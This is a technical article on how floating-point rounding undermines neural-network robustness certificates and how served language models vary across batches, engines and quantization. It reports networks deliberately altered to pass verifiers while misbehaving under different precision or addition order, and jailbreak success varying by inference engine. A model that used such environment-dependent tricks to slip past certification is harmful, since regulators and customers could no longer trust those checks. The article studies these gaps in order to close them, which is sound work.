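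The false certificates appeared at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the standard radii for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. Rounding must matter at a small enough radius, because the looseness of the check is at most L·ε and so shrinks with the radius, while the rounding error stays about the same size. The scale depends on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic the false certificates appeared at radii of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, and in 64-bit arithmetic at 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

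A second search tested whether any certified test image has a differently labelled picture within the standard radius, which is what a user of the certifier would want to know. For each certified image, an attack program took 200 steps towards a change of label from each of five starting points, considering only pictures with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. It found no such picture for any of the three networks. Such a search can miss counterexamples, but this result is expected. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at x and x′ must together exceed the slack in the check plus the amount by which L·ε overstates the real fall in the margin. Most test images pass the check with slack to spare, and the rounding errors are tiny in networks trained in the usual way.

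The rounding errors were that small because of those particular weights, and the certifier never checks their size. Murray therefore altered the three networks to make their rounding errors far larger, about a million times for MNIST, while hardly changing the networks in exact arithmetic. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. For 24 of those, the same search now found a picture within the radius that the running network labelled differently. The search refuted 204 certificates (2.5 per cent) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9 per cent) on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, since the search may have missed others.

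The exact-arithmetic certificate is therefore reliable in practice, at standard radii, for a developer certifying a network they trained normally themselves and run in 32 bits. A regulator or customer who receives weights from someone else cannot rely on it in the same way, because the check cannot distinguish the altered networks from the unaltered ones. Both have the same Lipschitz constants, nearly the same margins and almost the same accuracy.

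### Adding rounding to the check

One solution is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard point out that if weights and activations are restricted to multiples of fixed steps, and the steps are large compared with any possible error, the program can correct each result to its exact value. But this requires a different network. Murray keeps the original network, keeps L for the exact version, and calculates a separate limit on how much rounding can change the margin.

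The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Let D_ℓ be a limit on the distance between the rounded and exact outputs of layer ℓ, for every input within the radius. Then

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ, with D_0 = 0.

The factor α_ℓ is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm and accounts for the error arriving from earlier layers. The term β_ℓ is the new error from the layer's own arithmetic, which grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the sums. For a sum of n products, the relative error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, or roughly n·u, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. The first layer of the MNIST network adds 784 products, so its relative error is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁵. These limits hold for any order of addition, provided each operation rounds in the standard way. The certifier must also confirm that no intermediate number can grow too large for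 the format, because the error formula would then fail.

The last layer turns these limits into two allowances for the margin: E_centre, for the original input x, and E_ball, for any input within the radius. The new check is

m(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

It needs both allowances because the Lipschitz step applies only to exact margins, while the reported margin at x and the margin in the conclusion, at x′, are both rounded. In the worked example each allowance is 0.006, so the input fails, because 0.310 − 0.300 − 0.012 = −0.002. With a reported margin of 0.320 it would pass.

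Murray ran the new certifier on all the counterexamples from both searches, and it rejected every one. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the standard radii, so it also rejected thousands of images for which no search had found a counterexample. The rounding errors in those networks are too large for the method to show that these images are safe.

Worst-case formulas tend to overstate the rounding error, but a developer can get a tighter limit by measuring before deployment. The developer runs the same network on x in 64-bit arithmetic, where each rounding error is about 500 million times smaller. The difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit activations, plus a small limit on the 64-bit run's own error, replaces the worst-case figure at x. The developer can't measure every other input within ε of x, but can still tighten E_ball by using the sizes of the activations at x and a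 limit on how much they can change within that radius.

### What the guarantee costs

Murray evaluated six networks on full test sets: the three image classifiers, one network for particle-physics data (HIGGS), and two for handwritten characters (EMNIST), with 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and that the certifier proved robust.

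| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

On five of the six, including rounding lowers the result by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points, and using measurements recovers part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the loss is 19 points, or 8.4 with measurements. This loss is larger because of the inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and a large overall magnitude, which raises the rounding allowance, while the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141 is small. On average, the allowance was 1.09 times the robustness requirement L·ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.08 times on the 62-class EMNIST network. Network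 size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point.

Width has some effect. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, though with measurements the loss never exceeded 1.4 points.

Few public tools account for rounding in the network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among those that assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third, is an exception, and Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developers' statement that it is sound for floating point on ordinary processors. Murray compares against ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that follows bounds through the network neuron by neuron. In its own 32-bit setting, ERAN proved almost nothing on four of the five image datasets, so Murray modified it to allow for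 less rounding error than a sound verifier should. The modified ERAN still verified only 17.5 per cent of Fashion MNIST and 0.7 per cent of the 47-class EMNIST set, where Murray's certifier with measurements verified 79.1 and 70.1 per cent. On MNIST the modified ERAN did slightly better, with 96.7 per cent against 95.3.

ERAN's analysis adds a rounding-error term to each product, and these terms compound through the layers. Murray's certifier adds a single allowance for rounding at the end. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Even at its slowest setting, and with the one-off calculation of spectral norms included, Murray's certifier was 11 to 26 times faster. That calculation was the main obstacle for the 2025 certifier, which used exact fractions and took tens of hours for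 CIFAR-10. The new version takes 19.5 seconds because it uses 64-bit arithmetic, and it tracks its own rounding error.

The comparison favours Murray's method because all the networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, but it also favours ERAN, which had to certify a smaller set of altered pictures around each input.

### What the proof leaves out

The result depends heavily on precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates when rounding was included. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither could certify anything. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds n = 3,072 products, and with a unit roundoff u of 1/2,048, n·u is 1.5, which makes the error bound useless. Language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this would make useful certificates feasible at low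 precision. The method would also need to be extended to smooth functions such as tanh, which introduce rounding error when computed, and to the fused operations common in fast software. The largest of the six networks has only about four million weights.

Murray wrote the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step, and the only new assumptions are standard properties of spectral norms. But the program that produced the certificates is a separate implementation of about 2,000 lines of Python, which nobody has formally verified. Murray audited it and confirmed that its exact-arithmetic core reproduces the 2025 certifier's outputs on the three original networks. Generative AI helped write both the proofs and the Python. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them, but a mistake in the Python could still produce a false certificate.

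The running network also has to follow the rounding rules the theory assumes. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero, which the main theorem does not allow. Murray therefore ran the networks in another library, one operation at a time, and also worked out a version of the theorem that covers TensorFlow's behaviour, but this version has not yet been checked in Rocq.

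*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines a network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, to narrow this gap between the proof and the program. Proofs use that definition with exact arithmetic and execution uses it with 32-bit arithmetic, so an export error cannot leave the proof describing a different network from the one that runs. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines, which the paper explicitly identifies as code the user has to trust.

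## Does a proof hold when the order and precision of the arithmetic are unknown?

Murray's certificates depend on knowing the deployed network's number format and how it rounds. A company may not know the format or the order of the additions if it verifies a network on one machine and serves it on another, or if it sends the weights to customers who run them on their own hardware.

Szász and colleagues argue that this undermines what most verifiers prove. If a verifier reports bounds B on the network's scores for every input x in some region, theoretical soundness requires only that B contain the exact scores f(x; θ). Practical soundness requires

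r(x; θ, E) ⊆ B for every x in the region,

where r is the set of score lists that the deployed network can produce in its environment E. A theoretically sound verifier has to allow for its own rounding, since it also runs on a computer, but not for the network's. Szász and colleagues say that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of achieves practical soundness.

Even theoretical soundness is still a research problem. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, reported unsound results from several leading verifiers. Their solver, JET, runs on a GPU and rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The verifier PyRAT does the same on ordinary processors, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, a machine-learning library that doesn't let users control the direction of rounding. JET's bounds enclose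 the exact value of each quantity, so they too describe the network in exact arithmetic.

### Bounds that follow the wrong order

The simplest way to bound a network's scores is interval arithmetic. The verifier replaces each number with an interval that must contain it, adds the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and rounds outward. Take the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision, which can represent only even whole numbers just above 2⁵³. In the order (2⁵³ + 1) + 1, the first sum is odd, so outward rounding gives the interval from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. Adding the other 1 gives ends of 2⁵³ + 1 and 2⁵³ + 3, which round outward to 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 4. Szász compares this order with two others in the slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

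| Order of addition | Program's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

All three intervals are theoretically sound because they contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the verifier adds the two 1s first and the deployed program adds them last, one at a time, the verifier guarantees a result of exactly 2⁵³ + 2 while the program returns 2⁵³.

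Szász and colleagues prove that if the verifier performs the additions in the program's order, its interval bounds always cover the program's result. At each step the interval contains the program's running total, and rounding never puts a smaller number above a larger one, so the rounded total stays between the rounded ends. With a different order, the verifier's intermediate intervals describe totals that the program never computes, and the final bounds can exclude the program's result. A difference in precision can also cause this. For example, a single-precision program returns 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, but double-precision bounds exclude 0.

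One might hope to find a safe order, for instance by sorting the numbers before adding them. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting does not help. Each of the obvious ways to sort fails on some list of just three numbers ("size" here ignores the sign):

| Sorting rule | Verifier's order | Verifier's bounds | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, smallest first | (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 | (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³ |
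| Size, largest first | (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | exactly 1 | (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0 |
| Value, lowest first | (−2⁵³ + 1) + 2⁵³ | exactly 1 | (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0 |
| Value, highest first | (2⁵³ − 1) − 2⁵³ | exactly −1 | (−2⁵³ − 1) + 2⁵³ = 0 |

Trying every order of addition is infeasible for sums of realistic length. If a + b and b + a count as the same, there are three ways to add three numbers and 34,459,425 ways to add ten. For the 784 products in the first layer of an MNIST network, the count has more than 2,000 digits.

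### A network that passes in one environment and fails in another

To test whether this matters for whole networks, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. It labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the altered network did much worse in the second environment than it would have with random outputs. A tester who used only the first environment would see normal accuracy.

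Well-known verifiers were tested in ten configurations. None detected the network that depended on precision. Of the networks that depended on order, all ten configurations detected the easiest case, four detected the middle one and none detected the hardest. The four successes are weak evidence of practical soundness, since the same configurations failed on the hardest case. Each time a configuration missed a network, it verified one that gives wrong answers when the order or precision of the arithmetic changes.

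One objection is that Szász and colleagues built these networks to fail, and ordinary training may never produce anything similar. Murray's search supports this objection, since it found no false certificates for normally trained networks at standard radii. Jia and Rinard did refute proofs about normally trained networks, but only for images that the verifier could barely certify.

Szász and colleagues reply that the weights may come from a supplier the user has no reason to trust, the same situation in which Murray's altered networks obtained false certificates. Zombori and colleagues raised a related concern in 2021. They expected a designated authority to certify AI systems against safety standards, possibly using verifiers. A supplier would then gain from a network that passes the authority's check but behaves differently in use. Such a supplier might need to know very little about the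 customer's machines, because the differences Szász and colleagues give as examples are as broad as 32-bit versus 64-bit arithmetic, or a CPU (an ordinary processor) versus a GPU.

### Bounds that hold for every order

One repair is to use bounds that do not depend on the order, as Murray's certifier does. When a program adds n numbers, each rounding multiplies the running total by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. No number goes through more than n − 1 of these roundings, whatever the order. The program's result therefore differs from the exact sum by at most

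((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

For the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³, u is 2⁻⁵³ and the limit is just over 2. The bounds run from just below 2⁵³ to just above 2⁵³ + 4, which covers the results of all three orders. But the bounds can be wider than the range of possible results. The sum of 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 can come out only as 0 or 1, but the formula gives bounds of about −3 and 5 because it adds the absolute values of the numbers and ignores cancellation.

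Murray's computer-checked proof covers only addition from the first number to the last, and for other orders Murray relies on a standard textbook result.

An unknown precision is harder to allow for, because the formula depends on u. One could assume the coarsest format any customer might use. But u is 8,192 times as large in the usual 16-bit format as in 32-bit, and Murray's certifier could prove nothing at 16 bits. The formula also assumes rounding to the nearest value, though Murray notes that doubling u covers machines that always round in a fixed direction.

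Szász's group is developing two verifiers for this problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which it announced in slides dated February 2026. Both use an algorithm designed to handle the non-associativity of floating-point addition. Szász reports that they are the only verifiers that can bound the altered networks' behaviour, and that a paper is in preparation. The slides don't include running times or network sizes, so it is unclear whether the method would be practical for larger networks.

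### Fixing the environment

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network that a tool verifies and the program that actually runs. A verifier usually receives an ONNX file converted from the original network. Most publications assume that a guarantee about the file also holds for the original, although the conversion is largely manual and unverified. ONNX also doesn't define its operations formally. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted its documentation in September 2024, the entry for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, described the calculation in one sentence and gave no mathematical definition.

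Szász and colleagues advise developers to fix the deployment environment and verify the network for it. The developer would specify the number format, hardware, software versions and order of operations, and use a verifier that follows the same steps. Interval bounds then cover the program's results, by the proof above. A new GPU or library version that changed the order of operations would require a new proof.

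Some software makes the order of arithmetic hard to fix. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let developers fix which algorithm an operation uses, but ONNX's own runtime does not. They cite a study in which GPU software alternated between four ways of computing a convolution: a plain loop, a matrix multiplication, Winograd's method and a Fourier transform. Each performs different additions, so an interval verifier would have to cover all four or block three.

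If a library does not document the order of its additions, a developer may be able to discover it by experiment. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network computations, mentions FPRev, a tool that infers the order used by a given combination of software and hardware. The paper also notes that systems designed to remove the variation entirely are slower and take more engineering work.

A verifier also needs an exact description of the arithmetic in the fixed environment. George and colleagues supply one for 32-bit numbers in TorchLean, where they define the basic operations bit by bit. They prove in Lean that addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots return the exact answer correctly rounded, if nothing overflows and no operation is invalid. They also prove how to combine the error limits for single operations into a limit for a whole network, working from the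 inputs to the outputs. These proofs are about a model of 32-bit arithmetic, and George and colleagues still have to connect that model to what real hardware does.

### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the program itself. Plain C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, so a software verifier has the details that an ONNX file omits. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs released in October 2025. The programs range from single mathematical functions to whole networks, and each comes with a property to check, such as "applying ReLU to a number that is not positive returns zero". The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462.

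Testing verifiers requires correct answers from an independent source. For single-input functions, Manino and colleagues got these answers by trying every possible 32-bit input. They designed many of the networks so that the answer was known in advance, for example by encoding logic problems known to be solvable or unsolvable.

Another 331 programs came from the neural-network verification competition, whose tools assume exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples on the C versions, and 206 of 208 unsafe properties still failed. This suggests that rounding rarely removes a violation from ordinary small networks. Checking whether rounding had introduced a violation would have required the kind of proof that the benchmark is meant to test, so for 125 of the programs labelled safe, they had to trust the exact-arithmetic verdict.

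They gave each of the eight tools 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

| Tool | Correct | False alarm | Wrongly "safe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
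| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that does not exist. These waste an engineer's time but do not make an unsafe program look safe. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it declared unsafe networks safe, and they make up nearly a third of its 34 "safe" verdicts. Manino and colleagues also warn that some verdicts may be correct by chance, since random verdicts would be right about half the time.

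The tools did best on small pieces of code. On average, they gave correct verdicts for 42 per cent of the programs containing a single layer, but for less than 10 per cent in every category of whole networks. They averaged 3 per cent and zero in the two categories taken from the competition, although those networks have only 64 to 512 neurons. In one category of specially designed networks, ESBMC proved safety only when the layers were four neurons wide. For wider layers, it reached a verdict only in unsafe cases, which can be proved with a single counterexample.

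Even C code leaves the computation of functions such as the exponential to a mathematical library, which 180 of the programs call. When Manino and colleagues supplied the source code of one such library, MUSL, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on these programs disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given almost no verdicts on them before, gave dozens, and most were wrong.

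Progress since then has been uneven. Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC but ran it unmodified. The 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts and none wrong, the 2025 version 231 correct and 10 wrong, and the 2026 version 114 correct and none wrong. An earlier version had given 295 wrong verdicts because of a programming error that nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The reliability of a software verifier's proof therefore depends on the verifier's own code.

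The benchmark's networks were translated into C with tools meant for microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors. On such a device, the verified C program could be almost identical to the program that runs. Running a large model on a GPU involves much more complicated code, and the verification tools already fail on networks with a few hundred neurons.

### Arithmetic in which the order does not matter

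The last repair is to switch the network to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of one fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding such numbers is the same as adding whole numbers, so the sum is exact in any order unless the total exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

A wide enough running total removes that exception. The product of two signed 8-bit whole numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 784 products is at most about 12.8 million. A signed 32-bit whole number can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so the sum cannot overflow. If the running total had only 8 bits and stopped at its maximum of 127, the order would matter, because (100 + 100) − 100 would give 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) would give 100.

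Cordeiro and colleagues say that whole-number arithmetic can ease the problems of order and incorrect rounding and make results more reproducible, though verifiers then need different methods from those for real numbers. Mistry, Saha and Biswas give one such method in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. They translate the network's whole-number operations, bit for bit, into a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) problem for standard optimisation software. Their proofs therefore cover the rounded computation itself, as it runs on processors that support only whole-number arithmetic.

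The fixed-point network is still a rounded copy of the one the developer trained, so earlier findings about the original do not automatically apply to it. Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) on fixed-point versions with a guaranteed limit on their error. If each score is off by at most ε, then by the margin rule any decision the original makes by more than 2ε is the same in the fixed-point version, whatever order the hardware does the arithmetic in.

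## How much does the same model vary from one run or server to another?

Testers who want repeatable results set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding). If the arithmetic were exact, the same prompt would get the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, with the temperature at zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers continued to diverge after that.

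### How other users' requests change an answer

A language model runs on a GPU as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation. For a job of a given size, the kernels that produce text combine their partial sums in a fixed order, but the size depends on how many requests share the batch, so results can vary between runs. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. This counts against the common explanation that results vary because the GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and the program adds up their results as they arrive.

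In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself, while in a small one the kernel splits each sum among several cores to use them all. Server load therefore affects the results, because it changes the batch size, which changes the order in which numbers are added and how they are rounded. The server would return the same answers if an identical set of requests arrived together again, but a user cannot see or control the other requests and so cannot predict how the answer will vary.

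The rounding is coarse because many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1 both times. In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result.

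Errors of this kind matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding then chose a different word, and the two answers diverged.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities change when a prompt runs alongside different requests. It tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The variation was similar across models and chips. It was substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1, which the softmax function partly explains. If a token's score changes by a small amount δ, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at a probability of 0.5 but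 only 0.01δ at 0.99. Fu and colleagues conclude that models that are more often confident, or that write shorter answers, should vary less.

### Kernels that ignore the rest of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives bit-for-bit the same answer to a request whatever other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant versions of the three operations in a language model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, splitting the sums the same way at every batch size is enough, even when another way would be faster.

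Attention is harder because its sums run over all the text so far, and a kernel often has to split them to keep the GPU busy. A standard kernel sets the number of pieces according to the load, so it might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and two pieces of 500 under another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. It always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of the additions never changes.

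With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Matrix multiplication lost about 20 per cent of its speed compared with Nvidia's standard library. In a test of 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, the standard server took 26 seconds and the batch-invariant one took 55, or 42 with an improved attention kernel. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to code it had not yet optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving engine SGLang built on this work. Making outputs match across different GPUs or software versions takes measures beyond batch invariance.

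### How far test scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion weights, with greedy decoding, in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They report "up to 9% variation in accuracy" for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. The 9% is a standard deviation on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 percentage point. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

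The text varied far more than the scores did. In BF16, the model's responses to almost every MATH500 problem differed at some point across the 12 configurations. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happened on a few per cent of problems. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of the model's response length for a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the figure was 211.

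Averaging many random samples makes scores much more stable. When Yuan and colleagues drew 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of less than 0.9 points across configurations, for every model. One would expect this if rounding pushes answers in no consistent direction. Running everything in 32 bits also helps, but doubles the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full 32-bit operation and keeps the share of diverging answers below 3.4 per cent.

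A classifier makes a single decision, so a change can't carry over into later text. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and ran them under different serving conditions. Changing the batch size changed no labels in 32-bit arithmetic, but in BF16, a 16-bit format, it moved predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. The label changes were concentrated where the top two classes were nearly tied. Score changes can matter even when the top label stays the same, because a content filter that blocks messages above a fixed score could block a message in one batch and pass it in another.

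### Larger effects that are not rounding

The largest change in labels that Kasa and colleagues found came from padding, not arithmetic. Software that processes texts of different lengths together pads the shorter ones with blank tokens. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, the blanks went in front of the text, and the software counted each word's position from the first blank. A longer text in the batch therefore changed the position number of every word in the shorter ones, which gave the model a different input. Changing the padding alone changed about 10 per cent of predicted labels across the comparisons. Numbering only the real words removed the effect.

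Inference engines can also change a model's input or output without the user knowing. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines with a reference library, using the same weights, prompts and GPU, greedy decoding and one request at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 per cent with the reference library and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. This 16.6-point gap was the largest in the paper's main tests. In a repeat of the mathematics test on another type of GPU, the widest gap between engines was 17.2 points.

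Most of the difference came from two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and penalised the model for repeating tokens, which interferes with step-by-step calculation. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. Smaller differences remained once such settings matched. The engine LMDeploy broke exact ties between tokens arbitrarily, and changing that rule moved a score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.5 points, or seven questions. No single numerical optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

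Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The attacks' success rate on the same DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points across engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently on every engine. Pape and colleagues traced causes only for the mathematics and science questions, so the 8.9 points may include the effects of hidden defaults. The size of the variation matters more than its cause to someone relying on a safety test, because a user of the model gets the engine's defaults as well as its rounding.

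Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, tried to separate the effect of the inference framework from that of its settings. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights in five frameworks. With default settings, the variance between frameworks was 0.00190, on scores from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding and the same limit on answer length, it was 0.00074, so they attribute about 39 per cent of the variation to the frameworks themselves. The rest came from random sampling and from defaults such as maximum answer length, which is 16 tokens in vLLM and unlimited in Ollama.

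Even the 39 per cent is not all due to rounding. The LangChain framework ran the same underlying engine as the reference but handled the prompt differently, which moved Llama's scores by 0.049 on average. Masoudian and colleagues attribute vLLM's different scores on the Qwen model to its kernels, but vLLM matched the reference almost exactly on the other two models. The cause may instead be a repetition penalty. According to their list of defaults, the reference library applies one to Qwen but not to the other models, and vLLM applies none. They do not list a repetition penalty among the settings for the greedy runs.

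### The noise floor

If a model's decisions change when nobody has altered the model, a researcher has to know how often this happens before interpreting any other difference. Suppose a developer retrains a model slightly and 20 of its 2,400 decisions change. If restarting the old model can also change 20 decisions, the comparison gives no evidence that retraining had any effect.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this background level for two models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion weights. Both models choose from a fixed list of options, for example to identify what a bank customer wants or to decide whether an agent should call a tool. The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions were flips, meaning that two versions decided differently. The quantization rows compare each copy with the BF16 model on the same engine.

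| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 (0%) | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 (0.21%) | 0 (0%) |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, reference library to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, reference library to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
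| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| **Quantization to 8 bits**, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| **Quantization to 8 bits**, vLLM (FP8) | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| **Quantization to 4 bits**, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| **Quantization to 4 bits**, vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Quantization to 4 bits clearly causes more variation than any other source. For 8 bits, the result depends on which restart is the baseline. Q8_0 produced 21 flips on the 9B model, and quantization must have caused them, because Q8_0 ran on llama.cpp, where a restart changed nothing. The same 21 flips would look like noise if compared with the 20 from restarting the 4-bit copy, which ran on a different engine. Each version of a model therefore needs its own repeat run on its own engine.

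One repeat may not be enough to show how much a model varies between runs. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 4-bit copy of the 27B model three times, and the third run differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. They could not identify the cause. Between vLLM restarts, the grouping of requests into batches also changed, because the server handled 16 requests at a time, whereas llama.cpp handled one.

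Comparing overall accuracy would have hidden most of these changes. The 27B model's Q4_K_M copy answered 1,000 of the 31,275 questions differently from the original. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right, so the number of correct answers fell by only six. For each quantized copy of the 9B model, between 86 and 100 per cent of the changed answers were on the 16 per cent of questions where the original's top answer had a probability below 0.7. But the 4-bit NVFP4 copy also changed 11 answers among the 18,125 questions where that probability was at least 0.9.

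These figures come from one device and one family of models, so they can't be assumed to hold for others. Also, none of the decisions was a refusal.

### Refusals in different batches

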